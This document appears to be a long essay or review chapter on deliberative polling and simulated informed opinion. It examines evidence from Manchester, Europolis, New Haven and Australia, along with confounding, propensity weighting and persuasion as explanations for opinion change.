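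Luskin and colleagues constructed five indices, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The punishment index fell by 0.059. Support for police powers and resources fell by 0.062, for relaxing defendants' protections by 0.039, and for self-protection, such as neighbourhood watch schemes, by 0.034. Support for tackling the social causes of crime rose by 0.048. These shifts were between 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, and no average crossed the midpoint. An index would move by 0.05 if one participant in five moved one step along a five-point scale and everybody else stayed put.

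### Two polls with control groups

Shortly before the 2009 European Parliament elections, 348 people from across the European Union attended Europolis, a three-day event near Brussels where they discussed immigration and climate change through interpreters. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) compared the participants with 729 people from a separate sample who answered the same questions in April and August but did not attend.

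| Opinion | Scale | Participants, April to August | Control group, April to August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to immigration | 0–10 | 5.47 to 5.79 | 5.08 to 5.10 |
| Combat climate change even if it hurts the economy | 0–10 | 5.87 to 6.32 | 5.56 to 5.80 |
| Feel European | 0–10 | 7.11 to 7.53 | 6.76 to 6.83 |
| Want decisions made at EU level | 0–4 | 1.58 to 1.64 | 1.53 to 1.48 |

Participants became more favourable to immigration, while the control group's views did not change. On climate change, the participants' score rose by 0.45 points, but the control group's also rose, by 0.24, more than half as much. Without a control group, a researcher would have attributed the whole 0.45 to the event. The participants' climate score was even higher when the event ended, at 6.65, but nobody interviewed the control group then.

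Sanders then adjusted for people's starting positions, education, political leanings and several other characteristics. He estimated that the event's effect was 0.38 points on immigration and 0.37 on climate change. On a scale from 0 to 1, both would be a little under 0.04, within the range of the Manchester indices.

The participants also came to feel more European, although the EU itself was not on the agenda. Their support for making decisions at EU level did not increase significantly. The only other EU-wide Deliberative Poll produced no comparable shift in favour of the EU. Sanders suggests the topics may explain the difference, since immigration and climate change perhaps lend themselves to European solutions.

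Hotels and trained moderators make these events expensive, and later organisers have tried to do without both. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes an American poll on climate and energy in September 2021, in which 962 people met by video in 104 small groups with an automated moderator. The software queues speakers and gives them 45 seconds at a time. It prompts people who have not spoken, intervenes when someone is uncivil and takes the group through the arguments for and against each proposal. Participants decide whether they have discussed a proposal enough and which two questions to put to the experts. Those in the 2021 poll rated the platform at least as highly as participants in other projects had rated human moderators.

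Average answers changed significantly on 66 of the 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. On many questions, support among Republicans rose from around 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more, though most remained wary of a fixed 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and natural gas. Democrats became more supportive of a new generation of nuclear power plants.

The count of 66 out of 72 comes from comparing participants' answers only with their own earlier ones. The researchers also made a stricter comparison with a control group of 661 people, which they reported in detail for the 27 questions on which many Democrats and many Republicans had started at opposite extremes. Participants' answers changed significantly relative to the control group's on 22 of the 27. Opinions can therefore change a lot even without a human moderator and on subjects where the parties are far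 apart.

In both polls the control group was a separate sample of the public, rather than people who had agreed to attend and were then randomly assigned to stay home. It shows how news and events affected opinion over the same months. But people willing to spend a weekend discussing policy may also be unusually willing to change their minds, and Sanders acknowledges that this kind of comparison cannot rule that out.

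### How typical are these changes?

The sample's opinions usually change significantly. *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions*, a summary by the British public participation charity Involve, cites Fishkin's 2009 book *When the People Speak*, which counted significant changes in 72 per cent of 58 indices of policy opinion across nine national Deliberative Polls. Han, Fishkin and Luskin, in *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change*, reviewed 22 polls from around the world and found that significant net change was far more common than no significant change, though it varied with the issue and the setting. Luskin and Fishkin, in *Deliberation and Learning*, add that the people who knew the most by the end often accounted for a disproportionate share of the net change.

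A statistically significant change can still be small, because researchers can detect very slight shifts when several hundred people answer the same questions twice. In Manchester, for instance, the change of 0.034 on self-protection was clearly significant.

The best evidence on how much opinions change comes from *Deliberative Distortions*, which pools 21 polls with 5,736 participants and 139 policy issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, individuals moved by an average of 0.203, while the average net change was 0.092, regardless of direction. Somewhat more than half of the individual movement cancelled out, much as in Althaus's simulations of policy opinion.

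The 0.092 probably overstates how far whole samples moved, because the researchers calculated net change separately for each small group, which had about 15 members on average. If half the groups in a poll moved up by 0.05 and the other half moved down by 0.05, the average change per group would be 0.05, although opinion in the sample as a whole would not have moved. Manchester's range of 0.03 to 0.06 may be a better guide to the usual change in a whole sample. The 35-point rise in South Korean support for aid to the North is far outside that range.

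Voting intentions tend to move further than policy opinions. Fishkin and Luskin report that in a British poll just before the 1997 general election, the Conservatives and Labour each lost about 10 points and the Liberal Democrats gained about 20. One likely reason is that a balanced event gives a third party as good a hearing as its larger rivals, which an ordinary campaign does not.

In Australia in 1999, participants' support for replacing the Queen with a president appointed by Parliament rose by 16 points. The share who knew that the proposal would let the prime minister remove the president at any time, subject to later approval by the House of Representatives, rose from 16 to 73 per cent.

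Denmark's poll in 2000 on joining the euro is the main exception. Involve reports that support rose from 45 to 56 per cent, while Fishkin and Luskin report no appreciable change. Both descriptions are reasonable, because nearly all the undecided participants made up their minds and opposition also rose, from 37 to 43 per cent. Among those with an opinion, support rose only from 55 to 57 per cent. Fishkin and Luskin think that, through six earlier referendums on European questions, the Danes had already learned much of what they could learn from a Deliberative Poll. If so, they were already close to their informed opinion, and one would expect little change.

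Fishkin argues that an opinion people still hold after balanced discussion deserves more weight than the same opinion in an ordinary poll, because they have heard the opposing arguments. By that standard, the steady support for the death penalty in Manchester was a considered judgement, though the weekend may have tested it less than other opinions. The share of participants who knew that British courts could not sentence a murderer to death was 85 per cent beforehand and 80 per cent afterwards.

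### Who publishes the results

Most of this evidence comes from people who developed the method. "Deliberative Polling" is a registered trademark, and when Luskin and colleagues wrote up the Manchester poll, fees from the trademark went to a University of Texas centre that Fishkin and Luskin directed. They say that the trademark protects the standard of the events and that the fees pay for research. Outside sponsors have interests too. Media organisations paid for most of the early national polls, and regulated electricity companies sponsored eight regional polls in the United States about future energy needs.

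Organisers would find it hard to hide a whole poll with a disappointing result, because the events are public and usually televised. They have more freedom to choose which questions to ask, combine into an index and emphasise, and those choices affect a count such as "72 per cent of indices". Even Europolis is not fully independent evidence, because Fishkin and Luskin belonged to its research group. But Sanders, who wrote up its results, was not promoting the theory behind the method. He tested five explanations for the changes, including gains in knowledge, and found none satisfactory.

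## Do the simulations measure knowledge or the kind of people who have it?

A Deliberative Poll tracks the same people as they learn, whereas a simulation treats the gap in opinion between well-informed people and others as the effect of knowledge. But people who follow politics closely may also be more curious or confident than others, and they may care about different things. If these traits affect their opinions, a simulation that gives everyone the opinions of the well informed includes the effects of these traits as well as those of knowledge.

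Statisticians call a trait that affects both knowledge and opinion a *confounder*, and it can create the appearance of an information effect where none exists. Suppose 100 people have the same age, sex, income and education, and 40 of them are unusually curious. Foreign aid is supported by 80 per cent of the curious people and 40 per cent of the others, and in both groups support is unrelated to how much people know about politics. Overall support is therefore 56 per cent. Thirty of the curious people are well informed, but only 10 of the others are. Of these 40 informed people, 28 support foreign aid, which is 70 per cent. A simulation would therefore predict that support would rise by 14 points if everyone were well informed, even though learning more would change nobody's mind.

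Controlling for age, sex, income and education does not help because all 100 people are alike in those respects. Confounding can also hide a real effect if knowledge and the traits of informed people move opinion in opposite directions.

Dogmatism may be one of these traits. The philosopher Michael Hannon worries that politically knowledgeable people are especially prone to *motivated reasoning*, or handling evidence in ways that protect what they already believe. He relies mainly on work by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who think that knowledge itself helps people counter unwelcome arguments. Hannon suggests instead that strong party loyalty makes people both learn about politics and reason in a partisan way. If he is right, teaching people about politics would not make them dogmatic, but a simulation could still give them the opinions of dogmatic people.

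Ahlstrom-Vij replies that dogmatism can protect people who hear many lies. In his computer model, 500 simulated people each encounter 100 claims from two parties. The less knowledgeable people believe everything, while the knowledgeable ones are partisans who believe only their own party's claims, about half the total. Everyone gains a point for each true claim they believe and loses one for each false claim they believe. If 30 per cent of the claims are true, those who believe everything finish at about −40 and the partisans at about −20. If 70 per cent are true, the scores are about 40 and 20. Partisans therefore lose less when most claims are false, but they would do equally well by ignoring half of all claims at random, so the model gives no reason to think that their opinions are better than other people's.

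### A test on five presidential elections

One political scientist tested the confounding objection by running simulations like Bartels's for the American presidential elections from 1992 to 2008. He held about 20 social characteristics constant and measured knowledge with factual questions as well as interviewers' ratings, which Bartels had used. He complained that earlier researchers had rarely said what informed opinion should look like. Althaus, for example, analysed more than forty policy questions without predicting how opinion would change on any of them, and took any significant difference as evidence of an information effect, so a change in any direction would have counted in the method's favour.

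He therefore looked for patterns that should appear if information caused the changes. Delli Carpini, Keeter and Althaus had suggested that informed people better understand their real interests. A group's interests should not reverse every four years, so he checked how often its simulated preference switched between the parties. He also examined Bartels's idea that uninformed voters favour incumbents because they hesitate to support unfamiliar candidates. The results supported this idea when he used interviewers' ratings, though it does not apply to years when no incumbent ran. But the simulated changes did not fit several of the expected patterns, and he concluded that they most likely came from the psychological traits of informed people.

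He also found a problem in the statistical test that Bartels had used to detect information effects. The test checks whether an equation fits people's votes significantly better when it includes knowledge and its interactions with social characteristics. He replaced knowledge with the number of adults in the household who were eligible for the survey, which has a role in few theories of voting. The fit still improved significantly in three of the five elections. If that number were irrelevant and the test worked properly, three or more significant results out of five would occur only about one time in a thousand.

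Household size may be somewhat relevant, because adults who live with their parents or grown-up children may differ from couples and from people who live alone in ways that the 20 characteristics miss. The test can detect such hidden differences, and a researcher could mistake them for the effect of knowledge. The check therefore shows that passing this test is poor evidence that knowledge has an effect, though it does not show that knowledge has none.

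His main candidate for the hidden difference was values. Most of the surveys asked about egalitarian values and about authoritarian ones, such as the belief that children should be obedient. He changed people's scores on these values instead of their knowledge and recalculated how they would vote. He could change both values at once in three elections. In nine of the twelve comparisons from those elections, the margins of error around the predictions based on values overlapped with those around the predictions for fully informed voters. This means he often could not use the surveys to distinguish a more knowledgeable electorate from one with different values, but it does not prove that values explain the simulated changes, because wide margins can overlap even when the estimates are far apart.

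Learning might change people's values, so some of the effect he attributed to values may come from knowledge. He thinks people more often interpret information to fit their values than change their values in response to it, but he accepts that the question needs much more research.

### Would informed poor people move to the right?

Robert Erikson, a political scientist who studies public opinion, was unconvinced by Althaus's book for several reasons, and Caplan quotes one passage of his critique in Econlib's *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*. Erikson notes that Althaus's fully informed public favors free markets more and government services less, but is also more willing to pay taxes. On redistribution, the poor move furthest to the right, which brings the social classes closer together. Erikson remarks that liberal reformers would hardly have hoped for this.

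Caplan takes Erikson to assume that his colleagues are left-wing enough to reject the method because of this result. That would be a bad reason, since a finding can be unwelcome and true, but there is a better reason to be suspicious of the method. Few poor people get top scores on a knowledge scale, and those who do may be unlike other poor people. Some may have grown up in richer families or expect to earn more in future. A simulation that treats their opinions as a result of their knowledge will make poor people in general look more like the better-off, so it will show class divisions shrinking even if learning has no such effect.

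In Delli Carpini and Keeter's comparisons, by contrast, informed poor people supported job programmes more. The questions differ, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But one could present either result as the poor discovering their true interests, so it is hard to judge a simulation by whether its results look sensible.

### What a quiz score measures

Some researchers also doubt that the quiz measures knowledge well. The objection so far assumes that it does and faults only the comparison between people. A measure has *construct validity* if it captures the abstract quality that researchers have in mind, which here is *political knowledge*. *Reconsidering the Construct Validity of “Political Knowledge”* (2016) used a survey to show that how much people seem to know about politics, compared with other subjects, depends heavily on which questions the researcher picks,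 so the same public could look competent or ignorant.

This criticism weakens claims about how ignorant the public is more than it weakens simulations, which only need to rank people correctly by knowledge. But the choice of questions can also affect the ranking. Poor people might rank higher on a quiz about welfare rules than on one about party leaders.

The usual measures of political knowledge are at least consistent. Sekhon's *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies* cites estimates of their *reliability*, which is 1 for a measure free of random error. A special 27-question scale scores 0.89 and interviewers' ratings score 0.78, while ordinary questions about policy opinions score only about 0.4 to 0.6. Ahlstrom-Vij checked the six true-or-false questions in his 2019 British survey and kept only the four that seemed to measure a single thing.

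Neither kind of check can show what that single thing is. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that it is political knowledge because high scores are more common among people who are educated, well paid, older and likely to vote, as one would expect of a useful resource. But a measure of interest in the news would probably produce the same pattern.

Knowledge scores can also change for unexpected reasons. At Australia's 1999 Deliberative Poll on becoming a republic, the share of participants who knew that the Labor party was more in favour than the Liberals fell from 47 to 40 per cent. In *Deliberation and Referendum Voting*, Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues attribute the fall to the panels, which included supporters and opponents from both parties. Participants saw disagreement within each party, and this led some of them to answer the question wrong. A few weeks later the share was 65 per cent. The researchers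 suspect that, besides following the campaign, participants had looked up the answers to questions they thought they had got wrong.

### Should a simulation copy how informed people think?

Ahlstrom-Vij notes that Althaus counts ways of thinking as part of being informed, so Althaus does not regard everything besides facts as contamination. Someone who has followed politics for twenty years may spot a misleading statistic that a beginner with the same quiz score would accept. A simulation meant to show what people would think if they were informed in this fuller sense should include these ways of thinking.

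This reply works for habits people acquire by learning, but not for traits they already had. In the foreign aid example, following politics may have made the 40 people curious, or they may already have been curious as children. A single survey cannot show which is true, because it measures knowledge and curiosity at the same time.

In the chapter *The Temporal Dynamics of Information Effects*, Althaus (2003) allows that information effects could come from stable differences in values and political outlook. He proposes testing this with surveys from 1980 to 1998. If the effects exist because news reaches some groups later than others, the rest of the public should gradually move towards the simulated opinion as it learns. Simulated opinion should predict later public opinion poorly if the effects exist because informed people are a different kind of person.

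Even a successful prediction would leave some doubt, since the public might adopt informed people's views for reasons other than learning, such as a change in what party leaders say. A failed prediction would also be ambiguous, because the public may never learn what it would need to know.

Party loyalty is another possible confounder. Althaus held it constant, but his results barely changed when he left it out. Party loyalty therefore probably doesn't explain them, though curiosity, personality or values still could.

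### What better statistics can remove

Researchers have borrowed methods from medicine and economics to compare informed and uninformed people more fairly. Ahlstrom-Vij calculates each person's *propensity score*, which is the probability that someone with their social characteristics is well informed. He then gives more weight to informed people with low scores.

Suppose a survey includes 100 rich people, of whom 80 are well informed, and 100 poor people, of whom 20 are. Each informed rich person has a propensity score of 0.8 and gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. Each informed poor person has a score of 0.2 and gets a weight of 5. The 80 informed rich people now count as 100, and so do the 20 informed poor people, which gives the informed group the same mix of incomes as the whole sample. The same procedure balances the uninformed group. Ahlstrom-Vij also controls for social characteristics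 in the equation that predicts opinion. Statisticians call this combination "doubly robust", because either step can make up for mistakes in the other.

Both steps use only characteristics the survey measured. In the foreign aid example, curious and incurious people have identical propensity scores, so weighting would not change the false 14-point effect. Random assignment would remove it, because it would put about equal numbers of curious people in each group.

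The results can also depend heavily on a few unusual respondents. When Ahlstrom-Vij removed 431 people whose answers fitted the equation badly, out of roughly 30,000 in his 2019 data, the simulated shift towards remaining in the European Union rose from 4.3 to 6.5 points. But when Sekhon reanalysed Bartels's presidential elections with a method that gives less weight to voters whom the equation predicts badly, the information effects disappeared. They also disappeared when he kept the usual method but added party loyalty, ideology and interactions to the equation. Bartels had left out loyalty and ideology because learning may change them.

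Surveys that interview the same people several times can reduce this problem. Researchers can hold constant what people believed at the first interview, since later learning cannot have caused it. The blog post *What People Know isn't as Important as We Thought* (2011) discusses a 2011 article in which Matthew Levendusky used several techniques to reduce the bias in estimates from single surveys. The estimated effects of political information shrank, often to between a quarter and a half of their former size. His analysis concerned political behaviour, such as voting and participation, and the study of information more generally. If policy opinions followed the same pattern, Althaus's average shift of 6.5 points would fall to between about 1.6 and 3.3.

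Sekhon used American surveys from the 1970s, 1980 and the 1990s to match each person whose level of knowledge changed with someone whose level did not. He matched people on party loyalty, previous voting and hundreds of other answers from the first interview.

In 1980, people whose knowledge rating changed between January and June were 11 percentage points more likely than their matches to have changed their voting intention by September. In the 1990s the difference in September was 34 points. Sekhon also found that people who had learned where Ronald Reagan stood on five issues were 18 points more likely to have changed their intention, mostly towards Reagan. By election day, the less informed voters had changed their minds too, and none of these differences was still significant.

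This sequence resembles the gradual spread of news that Althaus had in mind. It also supports the view that campaigns give uninformed voters the cues they need, at least where parties are long established. In Mexico's 2000 election, which ended seven decades of rule by one party, differences between the groups remained on election day.

But the American result may understate the effect of knowledge. Interviewers' ratings contain errors, so some people whose rating changed had learned nothing, which makes any real effect look smaller. People also learn much less in one campaign than the difference between the bottom and the top of a knowledge scale.

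Sekhon adds that matching can estimate what would happen if one voter learned more while everyone else stayed the same, but it cannot show what would happen if everybody became well informed. Candidates, journalists and activists would then behave differently, which would also affect votes.

### Comparing simulation and deliberation

The best available check on the simulations is a comparison by Sturgis, who applied both simulation and Deliberative Polling to the same respondents. A weekend of discussion doesn't change how curious people are or how they were raised. If the simulations measured only the effects of such traits, there would be little reason for their results to agree with those of Deliberative Polls.

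Sturgis found that the two sets of estimates were broadly similar. Most of the strong effects on individuals cancelled out, so the overall changes were usually modest, but collective opinion shifted substantially on a significant minority of issues. He concludes that the agreement lends "some simultaneous support" to both methods. In his doctoral thesis, *Political attitudes* (2002), he had also combined regression with data from a British Deliberative Poll and concluded that unequal political awareness causes systematic differences between groups' political beliefs.

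Agreement between simulations and Deliberative Polls is persuasive to the extent that the two methods make different mistakes. Simulations can go wrong because informed people have unusual personalities, and Deliberative Polls can go wrong because the briefing booklet is slanted or participants want to please one another. These errors are unlikely to regularly push opinion in the same direction and by the same amount.

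Some errors could affect both methods, however. The experts who speak at a Deliberative Poll and the survey respondents with top quiz scores are both likely to be highly educated. If participants adopt the experts' outlook, and a simulation gives everyone the outlook of educated respondents, the two results may agree without showing what most people would conclude for themselves. Agreement also doesn't show that learning is the cause unless learning explains the changes in people's views during deliberation, and Sanders could not confirm that it did at Europolis.

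When most changes are small, the two methods can produce similar estimates even if they often disagree about the direction of change. If one method shows a rise of 2 points and the other a fall of 2 points, they are only 4 points apart. Similar averages therefore support the conclusion that most collective changes are modest. To show that a simulation also gets the direction right, the methods have to agree on the specific issues where opinion changes a lot.

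### Australia's referendum

In the Australian poll, held two weeks before the referendum, support for a president chosen by Parliament rose from 57 to 73 per cent among the 347 participants. Only 45 per cent of voters said yes in the referendum, although the government had spent 20 million Australian dollars to inform them.

Part of that gap existed before the event, since support was 51 per cent among people who were interviewed but did not attend. Most of the rest came from participants who wanted a republic but had hoped to elect the president directly. During the event, first-choice support for direct election fell from 51.5 to 20.5 per cent, while first-choice support for the proposal on the ballot rose from 21 to 64 per cent. Many participants had apparently decided that an election would fill the office with a politician. The share who thought a president should come from outside politics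 also rose, from 53 to 88 per cent, so participants' preferences changed as well as their beliefs.

Luskin and colleagues then used regression to see whether the people who learned most had moved furthest. Their equation predicts the change in a participant's vote from three things:

P₂ − P₁ = 0.245 + 0.341 I₂ − 0.676 P₁ + 0.066 G₁

P₁ and P₂ are the participant's voting intentions before and after the event, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. I₂ is her knowledge score at the end, from 0 to 1, and G₁ is the average initial intention of the other people in her small group. The equation here omits the error term. If two participants started with the same intention in similar groups, the equation predicts a change about 7 points more favourable to yes for the one whose final knowledge score was 0.2 higher. The group's initial opinion made almost no difference.

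This equation also allows a rough simulation. The average final score was a little under 0.8, and raising everyone's score to 1 would add about 8 points to the yes vote, taking it from 73 to roughly 80 per cent. The survey-based estimate and the event therefore both show opinion shifting toward yes, away from the referendum result.

They are not independent, though, because both rely on the same participants, booklet and experts. Participants came to accept the yes campaign's account of most of the disputed facts. For example, the share who thought a republic would need a new flag fell from 59 to 8 per cent. Luskin and colleagues concede that other experts might have produced a different margin, but they doubt the outcome would have changed. The eight regional polls on electricity used different speakers and booklets, yet their results were very similar.

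The original objection also applies to the equation. Luskin and colleagues use knowledge at the end of the event to measure knowledge gained, because people who already know a lot often learn the most but have little room to improve on a short quiz. But people who were attentive and good at absorbing arguments from the start also tend to have high final scores. They may have moved towards yes because of what they learned, or because they were more open to persuasion by the experts in the room.

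## Is it learning that changes minds in deliberation?

The Australians who knew most at the end of their weekend Deliberative Poll had also moved furthest towards a republic, but that does not prove that knowledge moved them. People who attend such an event could change their minds for at least five reasons. They may learn facts. Experts or other participants may persuade them with arguments that contain few new facts. They may read and think about the issue at home beforehand. They may drift towards the views of their group or of the organisers. Or the people who accept the invitation may be more willing than most to change their minds.

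Neblo argues in *Change for the Better?* that showing that deliberation changes opinions is not enough to justify it, because some causes of change would leave opinions no better, or even worse. The same problem applies to estimates of informed opinion. If participants changed their answers to please one another, their final answers are weak evidence of what the public would think if it knew more.

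### Who moved furthest in Manchester?

Luskin and colleagues used regression to test whether the Manchester participants who knew most at the end had changed their views most. For each of their five indices, they predicted a participant's change using her final score on seven factual questions and the distance between her initial position and the average of the others in her small group.

On four of the five indices, more knowledgeable participants moved further in the same direction as the whole sample. Someone who answered every question correctly moved further than someone who answered none correctly, by 0.066 on self-protection, 0.075 on punishment, 0.077 on defendants' rights and 0.100 on police powers. On a five-point scale, these differences would be about a quarter to two-fifths of a point. Knowledge made no difference on the social causes of crime, although average opinion changed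 about as much as on the other indices.

Education did not predict how far people moved on any of the indices. This matters because educated people tend to do well on quizzes, so a high score might just indicate education. Age, sex, class and other social characteristics also predicted little. Four of the 55 associations were significant, and chance alone would produce about three.

As in Australia, the researchers used final knowledge rather than measured gain, because people who start out well informed have little room to improve on a short quiz. Luskin and colleagues show algebraically that if these people learn the most, final scores track true learning better than measured gains do. People with large measured gains could even be those who learned least.

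Critics may find this unconvincing, because people could have scored high on the final quiz without learning much. Three of the seven questions were about politics in general, such as the number of members of Parliament, and participants got no better at answering them. The final score therefore partly reflects what people knew before they were invited. People with high scores may also have been more open to the experts' arguments from the start. And if knowledge brings people closer to their informed opinions, those who already knew a lot should have started out closest to theirs.

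### An experiment within a Deliberative Poll

A stronger test would change what some people hear and keep everything else the same. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues came close to this in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, a study held in New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. The 132 participants spent a weekend discussing two local issues: whether to expand, maintain or end passenger flights at the airport, and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new businesses or keep their own.

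The researchers randomly chose eight of the 16 small groups to start with the airport, while the other eight started with revenue sharing. In this first session, participants discussed their issue in small groups and put questions to a panel of experts. Afterwards everyone answered questions about both issues, and then the groups swapped issues.

By the time of the swap, all the participants had received the same briefing materials and had the same weeks to read them and talk to their families. They differed only in which issue they had just discussed. Reading at home should have affected both halves equally, so any gap between them had to come from the session. The comparison also controls for who agrees to attend, because everyone in both halves had agreed to attend for the weekend.

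The table shows average opinion on a scale from −1 to 1. Positive numbers mean that people preferred voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to local control, or preferred expanding the airport's service to ending it.

| Issue | Discussed first | Before the event | After the first session | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing | Revenue sharing | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Revenue sharing | Airport | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
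| Airport | Airport | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Airport | Revenue sharing | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Opinion on revenue sharing rose by 0.31 among people who had discussed it and hardly changed among the rest. When the rest discussed it later, their opinion rose by 0.32. This scale is twice as long as the 0-to-1 scale of the Manchester indices. On the Manchester scale, the rise would be about 0.16, more than double the largest change in Manchester.

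Opinion on the airport followed a different pattern. Support for expansion fell by 0.17 among the half of participants who had discussed it and by 0.09 among the half who had not yet done so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the second half discussed the airport, their support fell no further. Farrar and colleagues infer that most of the change happened at home, before the weekend. The evidence for this is thin because the fall of 0.09 was not statistically significant either. Participants also gave their first answers by telephone and later ones on paper, which may have affected the results slightly.

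The researchers think the session had less effect on the airport issue because people already knew more about it. In the year before the event, the main local newspaper mentioned airport expansion in 74 articles and revenue sharing in seven. At the start, participants correctly answered 39 per cent of the factual questions on the airport and 25 per cent of those on revenue sharing.

Knowledge of revenue sharing rose at the same time as opinion changed. Among the half of participants who discussed it first, correct answers rose from 24 to 64 per cent. Among the other half, correct answers rose only from 27 to 34 per cent before they discussed it, and then to 52 per cent afterwards. Because the order was random, we can be confident that the session increased knowledge and changed opinion. But the session gave people facts, arguments, access to experts and the company of others all at once,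 so these results don't show that the knowledge changed the opinion.

### Why knowledge explained little at Europolis

Sanders tried to separate these influences at Europolis, the European event on immigration and climate change. He first weighted the participants to match the control group in education, sex and interest in politics. This raised the estimated effect on views of immigration from 0.38 to 0.41 points, so differences in these traits do not explain the change in views. Participants may still have been unusually open-minded in ways that no survey question measured.

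He then looked for differences between participants whose opinions changed a lot and those whose opinions changed little. He considered how much their scores on a six-question quiz had risen, how highly their group rated its discussions, and how far they had started from their group's average. He also considered how much they said the briefing materials, experts, politicians and informal conversations had clarified their thinking. Of 72 possible effects across eight opinions, only four were significant, about as many as chance would produce, and one of those was the opposite of what he expected.

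People whose quiz scores rose more did not change their opinions in any consistently different way. Sanders also tested final knowledge, the measure Luskin and colleagues prefer. It made a significant difference to only one of the eight opinions. People who knew more at the end considered immigration a less serious problem.

Smets and Isernia, in *The Role of Deliberation in Attitude Change*, analysed the same event with different statistical models and also found that knowledge had a negligible effect. The best predictors of people's opinions were their predispositions, or long-standing outlooks, such as general feelings about immigrants or a sense of being European. Part of this result is unsurprising, because the researchers measured feelings about immigrants with questions such as whether immigration increases crime, and then used the answers to predict views on which immigrants to admit.

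Neblo explains that two accounts of deliberation make opposite predictions about the connection between people's political beliefs and their opinions on policy. If information helps people see which policies fit their beliefs, the connection should strengthen. If discussion leads people to ask what is best for everyone instead of what they personally prefer, it should weaken. At Europolis, the connection strengthened on immigration but weakened on the European Union and climate change, so neither account fits all three issues.

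Comparisons between participants can miss a cause that affects everybody. If every participant learned the same surprising fact and moved half a point because of it, quiz scores would not predict who moved furthest, even though the fact caused the whole change. A six-question quiz is also a crude measure of what someone learns in three days. The Europolis results are therefore good evidence that quiz knowledge does not explain who changes, but weaker evidence that information did not cause the average change.

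An influence from the event as a whole would be just as hard to detect. Sanders notes that the organisers of Deliberative Polls are generally liberal-minded academics, whose outlook may affect the atmosphere even when they try to be neutral. Participants who sensed this might become friendlier to immigrants without learning anything. Such an influence would also help explain why participants felt more European after an event that was not about the EU. Sanders suggests testing this by running otherwise identical events with different styles of presentation.

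### Persuasion by other participants

A factual quiz does not measure whether someone heard a good argument. In *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, Westwood (2015) used transcripts of an online Deliberative Poll to find out who said what to whom. The poll was about the 2004 American presidential primaries, and 264 people in 15 groups talked by voice over five one-hour sessions. Fourteen coders used software to help them record whom each speaker was addressing and how well the speaker justified the point. Speakers gave some justification in about 90 per cent of statements addressed to a particular person and 69 per cent of those addressed to the group.

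Westwood then counted the justified statements that participants received from people more liberal or more conservative than themselves. The four issues were the Iraq war, subsidies, free trade and protecting American jobs. For each statement from a more liberal person, participants moved an average of 0.21 to 0.34 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale. Statements from more conservative people were associated with smaller moves in the conservative direction, of 0.02 to 0.10 points, which were significant on three issues. Gains in knowledge about an issue did not significantly predict opinion change on any of the four issues.

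Westwood thinks knowledge may matter more in polls on obscure subjects, where participants arrive with little information. His participants discussed some of the most prominent issues of the year, on which many already held strong views. His suggestion fits the results from New Haven, where the sessions had much more effect on the less familiar issue.

Westwood's estimates may exaggerate the effect of arguments, because who heard which arguments was not random. A very conservative participant has many people to her left who can address her, and more room to move left than right. If she answers partly at random, her second answer will probably be less conservative than her first even if nobody persuades her. Westwood adjusted for how far each person started from the middle of her group, but not for in which direction. Speakers may also have addressed people who already seemed to be wavering.

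Persuasion and learning overlap. Someone who hears for the first time that a tariff on steel makes cars more expensive has learned something, even if it isn't on a quiz. Luskin and colleagues count new perspectives and interpretations as learning too, but they could measure only factual knowledge. A participant can learn something and still be unevenly informed, because she may hear more good arguments from one side than the other, depending on who is in her group.

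### Reading and reflection

Participants may change their minds without any discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied a citizens' jury, in which a small panel of members of the public heard evidence on an environmental dispute in Australia and then discussed it. The jurors' attitudes changed more while receiving information than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer conclude that private reflection may matter far more than theorists of deliberation usually assume.

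One small jury is weak evidence, but three citizens' juries on wind farms gave a similar result. The information phase had the most consistent influence on jurors' opinions, although the size and direction of the changes depended on who was in the jury.

These findings seem to conflict with New Haven, where people who had only had the chance to read about revenue sharing hardly changed their views. But the New Haven sessions included questions to experts, which would belong to the information phase of a jury. In both cases, the experts may have caused most of the change in views, with conversation between participants adding little.

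The order of events also gives information an advantage over discussion. If jurors hear the evidence first, it can change the minds that are easiest to change, and discussion can change only those that remain. To measure the effect of discussion, researchers would have to give everyone the same evidence and let a random half discuss it.

### Pressure from the group

If people changed their opinions to fit in, members of the same group should have become more alike. The Manchester poll had 20 groups and five indices, and opinions within the group became more alike in 53 of the 100 cases and less alike in the rest. The group's initial average had a modest influence on its members' opinions. On average, moving a participant from the group with the lowest initial average to the one with the highest would have changed her opinion by about 4 per cent of the scale, roughly half the difference that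 knowledge made on the four indices where it mattered.

*Deliberative Distortions* extends this test to 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue, from 21 Deliberative Polls. Opinions within the group became more alike in 59.5 per cent of these cases, but their standard deviation fell by an average of only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a group of 20 with widely spread opinions, two people at opposite ends could cause a slightly larger fall by each moving a tenth of the scale towards the middle.

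Groups did not usually become more extreme either. Their average opinion moved towards the nearer end of the scale in 45.4 per cent of cases, and overall it moved slightly towards the middle.

The researchers also checked for *domination*, which they define as the whole group moving towards the initial views of its socially advantaged members. They compared men with women, and people with more education or income with those who had less. On each measure, groups moved towards the advantaged members' views slightly less than half the time. Advantaged and disadvantaged members tended to move towards each other, and on average the advantaged moved a little further.

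These results make it unlikely that pressure within small groups causes most of the change in Deliberative Polls. They are weaker evidence against pressure from the event as a whole. If every group moved in the direction the organisers favoured, groups that started on that side would become more extreme and groups that started on the other side more moderate, and these shifts could roughly cancel out. A participant may also dominate a discussion because she is confident or well informed, whatever her sex, education or income.

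### How much of the change comes from information?

A rough calculation from the Manchester regressions predicts that a participant who started at her group's average on punishment would become less punitive by 0.013 if she answered none of the factual questions correctly at the end, and by 0.088 if she answered all of them correctly. At the average final score of 61.7 per cent, the predicted change is 0.059, which is also the average change the researchers observed.

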